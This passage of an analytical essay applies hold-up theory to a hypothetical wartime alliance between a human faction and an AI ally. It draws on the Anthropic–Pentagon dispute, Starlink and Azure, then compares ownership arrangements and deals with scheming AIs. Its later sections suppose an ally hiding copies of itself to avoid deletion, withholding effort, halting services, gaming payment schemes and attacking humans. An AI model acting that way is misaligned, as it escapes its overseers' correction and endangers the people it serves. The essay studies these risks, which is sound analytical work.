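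They find this pattern in American bases overseas, where hosts used successive renegotiations to win more money and more control. In the Philippines, for example, the 1947 agreement gave the United States its bases for 99 years, but a 1966 amendment moved the end date forward to 1991. American aid linked to the bases rose from $500 million over five years in the 1979 agreement to $900 million over five years in 1983, and then to $962 million over two years in 1988. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty, and the Americans left the following year. The theory explains the rising payments better than the departure. By 1991 the Cold War was ending and a volcano had buried one of the two main bases in ash, so the United States had less reason to pay.

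Cooley and Spruyt extend the argument to the end of empires. Departing powers often kept the right to use military sites for a limited time while the new state took sovereignty, which made independence easier to agree on. France kept a naval base and its desert test sites in Algeria on these terms in 1962, and Russia leased the Baikonur launch site from Kazakhstan after the Soviet collapse. They argue that European integration has lasted longer because its members built common institutions that made their promises more credible.

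These cases are closer to the scenario than Fisher Body is, because no ordinary court stood above the parties. But the governments involved had mostly decided not to fight over the asset, and the prediction about residual rights depends on that. In 1997 Ukraine leased naval facilities at Sevastopol, in Crimea, to Russia for twenty years, and in 2010 extended the lease to 2042 in exchange for cheaper gas. Ukraine held sovereignty, so renegotiation should have favoured it over time. In 2014 Russia seized the whole peninsula, using troops that included some already stationed there, and then cancelled the lease.

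The tenant had forces on the site, and the host could not remove them. A faction that leased machines to its AI ally might be in the Philippines' position, able to ask for more at each renewal. If the ally also ran the networks that guarded those machines, the faction would be closer to Ukraine's position.

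## What do recent disputes over military AI show about who has the last word?

Governments bargained with each other in the atomic project and the base agreements, but recent disputes over military AI have usually been between a government and a company. No AI system has been a party to these recent disputes. Claude, the model at the centre of the largest one, took no part in the negotiations, and nobody has produced evidence that it withheld effort to gain anything.

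The disputes are therefore evidence about the faction and the developer, not about how an AI ally would bargain. They show what a state does when a supplier keeps a say over a system its army already uses, and how the supplier responds. They took place during wars, when the army still needed the service, so they are weaker evidence about what happens after a victory.

### What the Pentagon had bought from Anthropic

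US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

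Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version, and the Pentagon decided whether to approve it for use. Anthropic owned the weights, but in practice the Pentagon and its partners controlled the copies they ran.

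It is hard to measure how much the military depended on those copies, but the time it allowed itself to remove them gives some indication. When President Donald Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Claude, several civilian agencies blocked it within hours or days, while the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days. The Pentagon's size may explain some of that difference.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

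Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have taken away Anthropic's right to decide how customers may use Claude, while the label would have left it that right but driven away other customers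 it could fall back on.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

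The government's leverage came mostly from outside the contract. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In an ordinary hold-up, a customer can threaten only to withdraw its own business, but the government could also threaten Anthropic's business with anyone else who wanted military contracts.

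Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of strong-arming the government. Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Such a rule would have let Anthropic bargain during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

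Anthropic's offer to help with a move to another supplier is also hard to reconcile with a hold-up, because a supplier that wants to exploit a customer's dependence has a strong incentive to make leaving difficult.

The government's conduct looks more like bargaining. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as a sign that the security reasons were a pretext for punishing criticism. The message may also have a simpler explanation, which is that Michael still wanted Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

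### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company brought two cases. In one, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. In the other, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
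|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate it |
| Does openly insisting on contract terms count? | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, if it could deny the Pentagon the use of the system |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential |
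| Notice to Anthropic | Too late to be fair | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the two wider bans | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that the majority's reading makes any contractor able and willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive a certain threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing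 En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements supported a different reading.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same sequence of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, so its refusal of a contract term must have caused the break. Lin noted that the prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and she thought the difference was that the dispute had become public.

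The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. In Lin's court, it dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, which the Pentagon could not reliably detect in such a large and opaque system. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. Lin had examined one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

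Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about models that stop unexpectedly. Anthropic's lack of an off switch does not fully answer that worry, because a refusal trained into the weights works without any signal from the developer. An army can hold a working copy of a model and still find that it will not do a particular task. In this case Anthropic chose the restrictions and said so openly, which is very different from an AI ally that decides for itself when to refuse.

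On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

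For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands under the 2018 Act, although Lin struck down the parallel designation. Hegseth's wider ban on any business with Anthropic has no legal force, but some contractors may avoid the company anyway out of caution. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

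### Stopping the purchase and controlling the model

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Lin's rulings did not require it to use Claude, and she distinguished its freedom to switch suppliers from the broader measures. But being able to stop buying a model does not give a customer the right to decide what the model may do.

An "all lawful uses" term would have given the Pentagon something close to a residual control right, because the Pentagon would have decided every question that the law left open. The existing contract explicitly prohibited two uses, but someone still had to decide whether a particular operation fell under them. The two sides had this kind of dispute during a military operation overseas.

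The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, which is a stronger form of the power to stop buying. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks. They therefore have the last word on what the military buys, but the ruling leaves Anthropic the right to decide what to train into its next model and on what terms to sell it. The government threatened to override that right only through the Defense Production Act, and it did not carry out the threat.

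In April 2026 Anthropic announced its next model, Mythos, and White House officials discussed with the company how they might work together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Control of the older copies had given the government no claim to a better system, so it still had a reason to deal with the developer it had called a threat.

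An earlier dispute involved only the power to leave. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) compares the Anthropic case with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google worked on Maven until many of its employees objected, then let its contract lapse. The Pentagon turned to other companies but did not try to stop other customers from dealing with Google.

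A victorious faction might have every power that the US government had or threatened to use against Anthropic, and perhaps no independent court to limit those powers. It could ruin a developer that refused its terms, but doing so would not guarantee it the next model, especially if the developer's staff could leave or work slowly.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a useful case even though it is not an AI system, because Ukraine's army depends on it and SpaceX can turn it off. SpaceX owns the satellites and runs the network. Ukraine, Poland and other donors bought many of the terminals, which are useless without that network. By April 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 terminals, according to Reuters, and had organised much of its drone warfare and battlefield communication around the service.

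SpaceX asked for better terms within months of the invasion of Ukraine. CNN reported in October 2022 that the company had told the Pentagon it could not keep funding Starlink service there and asked it to take over the costs, which might reach nearly $400 million over the next year. Musk soon withdrew the request, but the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX in 2023. The episode resembles a supplier raising its price once the customer depends on it, although SpaceX had never promised free service for the whole war.

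Musk also made decisions about where the service would work. He has said he refused an emergency request in 2022 to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered coverage cut during the Ukrainian counteroffensive of late September 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The reported threat that most resembles a hold-up involved Starlink, and it came from the US government, which did not own the network. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's critical minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink service. Musk called this false, and in March he promised that SpaceX would never switch off Ukraine's terminals or use them as a bargaining chip. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. The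 United States had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in March, so even if the report is right, Starlink was only one of several pressures.

Ukraine and its European allies looked for a second supplier. Germany paid for a service from the French satellite operator Eutelsat, but Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 Eutelsat terminals in April 2025. Ukraine also kept working with SpaceX. In February 2026 the two blocked every terminal not on an approved list, to stop Russian troops from using the network. This helped Ukraine, but it also showed how precisely SpaceX can choose whom to disconnect.

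### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had built the system over several years and controlled the recordings, but Microsoft owned the service and the data centres, some of which were in the Netherlands.

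Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

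Microsoft doesn't appear to have asked the unit for money or better terms. Microsoft itself was under public pressure from journalists and from employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli military.

The unit lost less than the size of its archive suggests. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centres within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal had not harmed the military's operations. The official had reason to play down the damage, but the account is plausible because the unit could copy its recordings and move them to another large cloud company. An army that lost a tuned model and had no copy of the weights would have more trouble replacing it.

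### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine also has a vast store of drone video, recorded by its forces, that foreign governments and companies want. One Ukrainian system alone, OCHI, had gathered two million hours of it by late 2024, its founder told Reuters. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called the country's data one of its "cards" in dealing with its partners.

Ukraine has tried to share the benefits of its data without handing the data over. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in January 2026 that allies would be able to train AI models on it. Under the arrangements he announced in March, allies and companies train their models on a Ukrainian platform, using labelled images and video, but have no direct access to the sensitive databases behind it. Ukraine keeps title to the archive and can withdraw a partner's access.

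This gives Ukraine more control than sending out copies would, but it can't undo the training a model has already had. If partners may take their trained weights away, Ukraine's remaining advantage is its supply of new data, which partners need because drones and tactics change quickly. That advantage would shrink when the fighting stopped. A company that needed no more data could then charge Ukraine a high price for a model trained on Ukrainian war data.

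A country can also depend on a foreign platform. In January 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, introduced a separate data room for Ukrainian developers, built with software from the American company Palantir. Even if Ukraine owned every recording, it could still depend on a foreign supplier for the tools that make the recordings useful.

No public threat over access to the data has emerged, so this case shows how a state prepares for a hold-up rather than how one happens.

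### Who could switch it off

| | Title | Who could switch it off | What each side had sunk | Reported threats | What the weaker side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic owned the weights | The Pentagon and its partners, for deployed copies | Anthropic: clearance and special models. Pentagon: systems and work built around Claude | The government threatened exclusion or compulsion | Anthropic refused and sued |
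| Starlink | SpaceX owned the network, Ukraine and donors many terminals | SpaceX | Terminals, training and tactics | US negotiators reportedly threatened a cut-off, which Musk denied | Ukraine stayed and sought a second supplier |
| Azure | Microsoft owned the service, the Israeli unit controlled its recordings | Microsoft | The unit's storage and analysis system | None known from Microsoft before it acted | The unit reportedly moved its data |
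| Battlefield data | Ukraine | Ukraine, for access but not for what models have learned | Ukraine: collection and labelling. Partners: model development | None known | Partners accept training on Ukraine's platform |

SpaceX and Microsoft could act at once because they ran the services their customers used. Anthropic could not, because its model ran on other companies' machines under the Pentagon's control. The Pentagon was therefore safer from a sudden cut-off than Ukraine was, but it still had reason to care about Anthropic's terms, since a customer that expects to want the next version has to deal with the developer.

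Having substitutes mattered at least as much. The Pentagon had OpenAI and others, and Unit 8200 apparently had Amazon. Ukraine had no comparable network and so put up with more. In the scenario, a faction would be in the Pentagon's position if its AI ally was one of several equally capable systems, and in Ukraine's if the ally was the only system able to win the war.

### Were these hold-ups or disputes of principle?

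A dispute over military AI need not involve either side exploiting the other's sunk investment. Coase made a similar objection about Fisher Body and GM, whose quarrel he thought was ordinary business. A company may refuse to allow a use of its product because it thinks the use is wrong, and a government may insist on a term because it thinks elected leaders should direct its army.

Microsoft's decision fits this reading best. The company enforced existing terms, kept its other business with the same government and asked for nothing in return. Musk's refusal over Crimea also looks like a judgment about the risk of a wider war, whether or not a private individual should have made it.

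The Anthropic case is mixed evidence of hold-up. Both sides gave reasons of principle, neither is known to have asked for money, and Hegseth's rule applied to every AI supplier. The dispute also arose over a new platform, for which either side could fairly propose new terms. But the Pentagon demanded an end to restrictions it had accepted for two years, and backed the demand with threats to Anthropic's other business. Klein's account of hold-up doesn't require bad faith, so even a government that sincerely believes in a principle could be holding up its partner if it uses the partner's exposure to get its way.

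One practical sign of hold-up is that the party making the demand would rather keep the relationship on better terms than end it. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted better terms. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon leave, and Microsoft withdrew. The reported American threat over Starlink would be the clearest case of hold-up, because it used Ukraine's dependence on the satellite network to press an unrelated demand for minerals.

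A supplier that acts on principle may be more dangerous to the side that depends on its service than one that wants a larger share. The two sides can usually reach a bargain over shares that keeps the service running, but a developer or an AI ally that considers a use wrong may refuse any offer. The faction would therefore need to learn before the war which uses its supplier considers wrong.

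## Which division of ownership would limit hold-up, and at what risk?

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because the law lets a company own property, make contracts and sue, but Claude could not have done so. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that under current law an AI system has no rights or duties, however capable it is, and belongs to whoever created it. The owner may copy, change, restrict or delete it. If someone promises the system computing time in return for work and breaks the promise, the system has no claim against them. If they keep the promise, the owner can take the computing time.

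Some American states have made part of this law. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 denied legal personhood to AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. In the scenario, any lawsuit over the wartime agreement would therefore be between the developer and the faction. If the developer sided with the faction, nobody could sue on the AI ally's behalf.

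Legal rights would not be enough to protect the ally after a decisive victory. Salib and Goldstein concede that a contract in which humans and an AI system promised not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because the winner of a fight could capture or destroy the courts. A faction that has just won a war may already control the courts, and could ignore any ruling in its ally's favor.

The victorious faction might obey if it wanted something from others who were watching. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreign companies or resident non-citizens into ruin, although neither group can vote, because the government would lose the benefits of trading with them. A victor that needed foreign loans or other AI developers' help would have a similar reason for restraint. Legal title would also protect its holder better if the asset was in a country the faction did not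 control.

### If the faction owns everything

A faction that holds the weights, machines and data can cut the AI ally's share after the war, to 15 out of 100 in the earlier example, without a court's help. The ally expects this, so it invests less during the war.

Faction ownership also makes a misaligned ally easiest to correct, because the faction can retrain it or switch it off. But this works only if the faction controls every copy, and an ally that expects to lose everything when the war is won has the strongest reason to hide a copy before then.

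Salib and Goldstein think this kind of ownership leads to conflict. In their model, humans and an AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes deleting or retraining the system.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

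Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had been peaceful.

The result depends on the assumption that a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by leaving it alone. That is plausible when whoever strikes first usually wins, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. They chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

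The faction could promise not to delete its ally. In the model, such a promise can give an obedient AI 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and leave humans with 3,500. But the arrangement fails if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to obey and humans need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Humans also give something up for as long as they keep the promise, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep it.

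### If the AI ally holds assets of its own

On efficiency alone, the earlier example favoured ownership by the AI ally, although the ally could then demand better terms from the faction.

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI property rights as a way to prevent violence. They propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI system could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for example, and a court could settle any dispute about payment.

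In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack is worth up to 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, peaceful trade has earned each side more than an attack would have.

That calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. If future gains are discounted heavily enough, no number of exchanges would outweigh an attack, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. For example, if every exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side can expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, and an attack remains the better choice. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for continued exchange to be better. These figures are only illustrative, and gains that grew over time would make the condition easier to meet. But just after a war, two armed former allies may not expect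 their exchanges to continue for long.

Trade also does not remove the option of war. Salib and Goldstein recognise that attacking is still each side's best response if it expects the other to attack. Suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that trades gets 6,000 if the other also trades and nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if the other also attacks. Trading is then better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, before they are dangerous, partly because this would show that humans intend to cooperate.

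People must also have something to sell. An AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if this freed scarce chips for more valuable work. But if energy were scarce, as it might well be after a war that had damaged power stations, people would be competing with the system for something they need to live.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but none of the groups involved could copy itself or expect to outgrow the other within a few years.

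Owning property might also restrain an AI system by giving it a stake in everyone's property being secure. If it took what humans owned, other AI systems might take what it owned. This risk would be a stronger reason for restraint if the system were one of many AI systems that owned property than if it were a single ally powerful enough to set the rules.

Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AI systems, but they oppose giving them a right to privacy, to improve themselves or to make copies without oversight. They also suggest that AI systems with property might have to report how they use their compute and hand over copies of their weights. In the scenario, handing over the weights would bring back the hold-up problem, because a faction with a working copy could run the ally without paying it. To prevent this, an independent regulator would have to keep the copy and let the faction use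 it only in an emergency.

### If a third party holds the assets

*Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, proposes something like a trust. A schemer is an AI system that secretly pursues goals its developers would reject. The proposal concerns schemers that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, but that can sabotage safety work or help make a more dangerous successor safe.

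The developer would give a foundation money earmarked for the AI system's interests. In return, the system would stop any sabotage, reveal security flaws it knew about, or help with research. Trustees would keep most of the money invested until society was stable and people had better tools to check whether the system had kept its word. They could then spend it as the system wished, within the law and without endangering humanity.

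The schemer might accept because its alternatives are poor. It probably can't take over by itself, and a more powerful successor might not share its goals or reward it for its help. Humans already exist and can make it an offer now.

In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) relies on individuals instead of a foundation. A developer would sign contracts with people the AI system trusts, agreeing to pay them if the system behaves well, and they would promise the system to spend the money as it asks. Courts could enforce the contracts but not the promises. This arrangement does not require AI personhood, which Nardo doubts is desirable or likely to come soon enough.

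One reader of the proposal suggested an escrow agent, so that the trusted people would not be tempted to keep the money. Another asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting the trusted people or quietly settling with them. Nardo also admits that the contracts might fail if someone seizing power destroyed the legal system, which is close to what could happen after the war in the scenario.

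A trust for the AI ally would therefore need to be somewhere the faction could not reach, such as a neutral country with its own courts. Its custodian would need fixed duties, so that it could not demand a share. The effect on investment would depend on how well a later review could measure the ally's effort, since an ally that expected a fair review would have more reason to work hard.

If the ally turned out to be misaligned, the trustees could refuse to pay. That would deter an ally that wanted the money and expected them to find out, but not one that thought it could win a fight.

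### If neither side can act alone

The faction could keep the machines while the AI ally's side kept the weights. In the earlier example, this division gave the lowest total, 210 out of an ideal 250, because each side could hold up the other.

The split would need no outside enforcement, because neither side could run the system alone. But a copy of the weights would end it immediately. A misaligned ally could not act without the faction's machines, but it could refuse to run services that the faction's cities and army depended on.

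The two sides could limit the damage by requiring joint consent for only a few decisions. For example, the faction might run the system for everyday work but need a custodian's agreement to delete it or use it against civilians. This would leave fewer chances to block ordinary work, but it would also slow an urgent shutdown. The faction would therefore probably want the power to suspend the system immediately and explain why to the custodian afterwards.

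### If payment follows each task

The less the faction owes when the war ends, the less it can gain by breaking its word. Suppose it agrees to pay the AI ally 480 for two years of help. If the whole sum is due at victory, the faction can save 480 by refusing to pay, but if it pays 20 at the end of each month, it can save only 20. If it paid 10 at the start of each month and 10 at the end, neither side could lose more than 10 if the other broke its word.

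During the war, the faction has a strong reason to pay its ally because it will need the ally's help again next month, but that reason weakens as victory approaches. Similarly, cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on neither side knowing which exchange will be the last. An ally that expected the war to end soon might insist on more payment in advance.

Monthly payment does little to protect long-term investments. If the ally spends the first year learning the faction's procedures, much of the benefit comes later, when the faction may refuse to pay extra for it. The ally could also raise its price before each urgent task, unless prices were agreed in advance or the faction had another supplier.

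Computing time that the ally uses immediately on its own projects would be a natural way to compensate it. The faction can't take back a calculation that has already run, and the ally doesn't accumulate wealth it could use in a later fight. But the ally might use the time to plan an escape, so the faction would want some say over the projects.

The table compares the five arrangements. Apart from the totals for investment, which come from the earlier example, its entries are inferences.

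| | Who could hold up whom | Investment during the war | Who enforces it | If the AI ally is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction owns everything | The faction can cut the ally's share, and the ally can only withhold effort | The ally invests less (total 216 of 250) | The faction, by possession | Easiest to correct, unless it has hidden a copy |
| AI ally holds its own assets | The ally can demand better terms | The ally invests more and the faction less (total 234) | The ally, by possession, or courts the faction does not control | Hardest to correct |
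| Third party holds assets in trust | Neither side easily, but a custodian with discretion could press both | Depends on how well a later review measures effort | The custodian and its local courts | The custodian can refuse to pay but cannot stop a revolt |
| Assets split between the sides | Each can block the other | Both invest less (total 210) | The split itself, until someone copies the weights | It cannot run alone, but it can halt services |
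| Payment after each task | The ally can raise the next price, and the faction can refuse one payment | Weak for learning that pays off later | The faction's need for the next task, until victory | It gains little wealth but has little stake in peace |

Some of these arrangements work better together. A trust could hold a bonus for long-term work, for instance, while monthly payments covered the rest.

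### Are human promises the main obstacle?

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris see the central obstacle to deals with AI systems as humans' difficulty in making credible commitments. One reason is that developers control much of what a system sees and remembers, and regularly test it on invented situations, so a system that receives an offer may reasonably suspect that it is another test.

Lukas Finnveden suggests three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Developers could promise never to stage fake deals. They could choose a string of text, always tell the truth when it appears, and block outsiders from using it. They could also promise to compensate any system that harmed its own interests by helping humans, especially if they had deceived it. Finnveden would still allow some deception in safety tests, because giving it up completely would make dangerous systems harder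 to detect.

A faction at war would find such a policy hard to keep. It routinely deceives its enemies, and might want to mislead its AI ally about the front line or the money in a trust. The ally would be harder to fool if it could check many independent sources. Nardo makes a similar point about AI systems that work freely online, where a developer would have to fake video calls as well as emails. But a commenter, David Manheim, replies that such systems are also harder to monitor. A faction that wants its ally to believe its promises may therefore have to give up some control over what the ally can see and do.

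Even honest promises might not produce a deal. Suppose the ally would give up a hidden copy of itself for a guaranteed payment of 30, and the faction would pay up to 50 to be certain the copy was gone. If the ally thinks there is only a 50% chance that the faction will pay, it asks for 60, which is more than the faction will offer. If the ally trusted the faction completely, it would accept 30. But if the faction thinks there is only a 50% chance that the ally will give up its last copy, it will pay at most 25, so there is still no deal.

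The faction would have less doubt if it bought something it could check immediately. For example, it can test whether a security flaw is real, but it can't easily confirm that no copy exists anywhere.

Developers also know little about what AI systems want. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, rather than lie to them. In return, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass its objections to Fish, who led Anthropic's model welfare work. One experiment on an older model can't settle the matter, but it suggests that money may not be what persuades an AI system.

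A badly designed offer might even encourage misbehaviour. Transformer gives the example of paying a system $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed in the past. The system might then scheme more and save the evidence so it can claim the payments.

Some critics think the terms don't matter. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, another commenter, objected to Nardo that a sufficiently advanced AI system would always gain far more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo answered that the proposal is for systems that can't yet win decisively. But an AI ally that has just decided a war may be stronger than the systems these proposals are meant for.

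In the scenario, the main obstacle probably depends on who holds the assets after victory. If the faction holds them, the ally has more reason to doubt the faction's promises. If the ally has its own copies and compute, the faction has more reason to doubt the ally's promises, and more honesty from the human side would not solve that problem.

### What could serve as a hostage?

In a 1983 article, Williamson described how partners who can't rely on a court can offer a hostage, meaning something they would lose by breaking their word. For instance, a buyer might pay for part of a supplier's specialised plant, so that the buyer would lose money by cancelling the order.

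A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but not to the party that holds it, because otherwise the holder may be tempted to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the one his rival would be less eager to keep.

Suppose the faction has promised the AI ally 50 a year but could force the ally down to 15 after the war. Breaking the promise would gain the faction 35 a year, so it would keep the promise for one year only if it expected to lose more than 35 by breaking it. If there were only a 50% chance that the custodian would take the hostage, the hostage would have to be worth more than 70 to the faction.

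The faction could deposit money with a custodian in a neutral country as security for its promise. If the faction broke the promise, the custodian could give the money to a cause that neither side favoured. Giving it to the AI ally would be a mistake, because the ally might then try to provoke a breach or fake evidence of one.

A hostage for the AI ally to give is harder to find. Its weights fail Williamson's test because they are what the faction most wants to keep. Payment that the ally has earned but not yet received would be better, provided that a third party held it and the faction gained nothing if the ally forfeited it. Any hostage would work only if the ally minded losing it.

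Salib and Goldstein consider a more drastic way to prevent an AI attack, a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if one occurred. Losing those chips might hurt the AI badly but people only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. A faction whose command system ran on the same chips would lose much more. It could also create hold-up by threatening to trigger the system whenever it wanted better terms.

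Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, worries that research on credible commitments to AI systems will also make blackmail more credible. He fears that individual researchers may start negotiating with dangerous systems on their own, and suspects that no major government would accept the approach. In the scenario, the government itself has made the alliance, so his point about authority matters less. But the faction would still need rules about who could bargain with the ally, or the ally might persuade a junior officer to grant what the leadership had refused.

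### Protection for the ally or control for the faction

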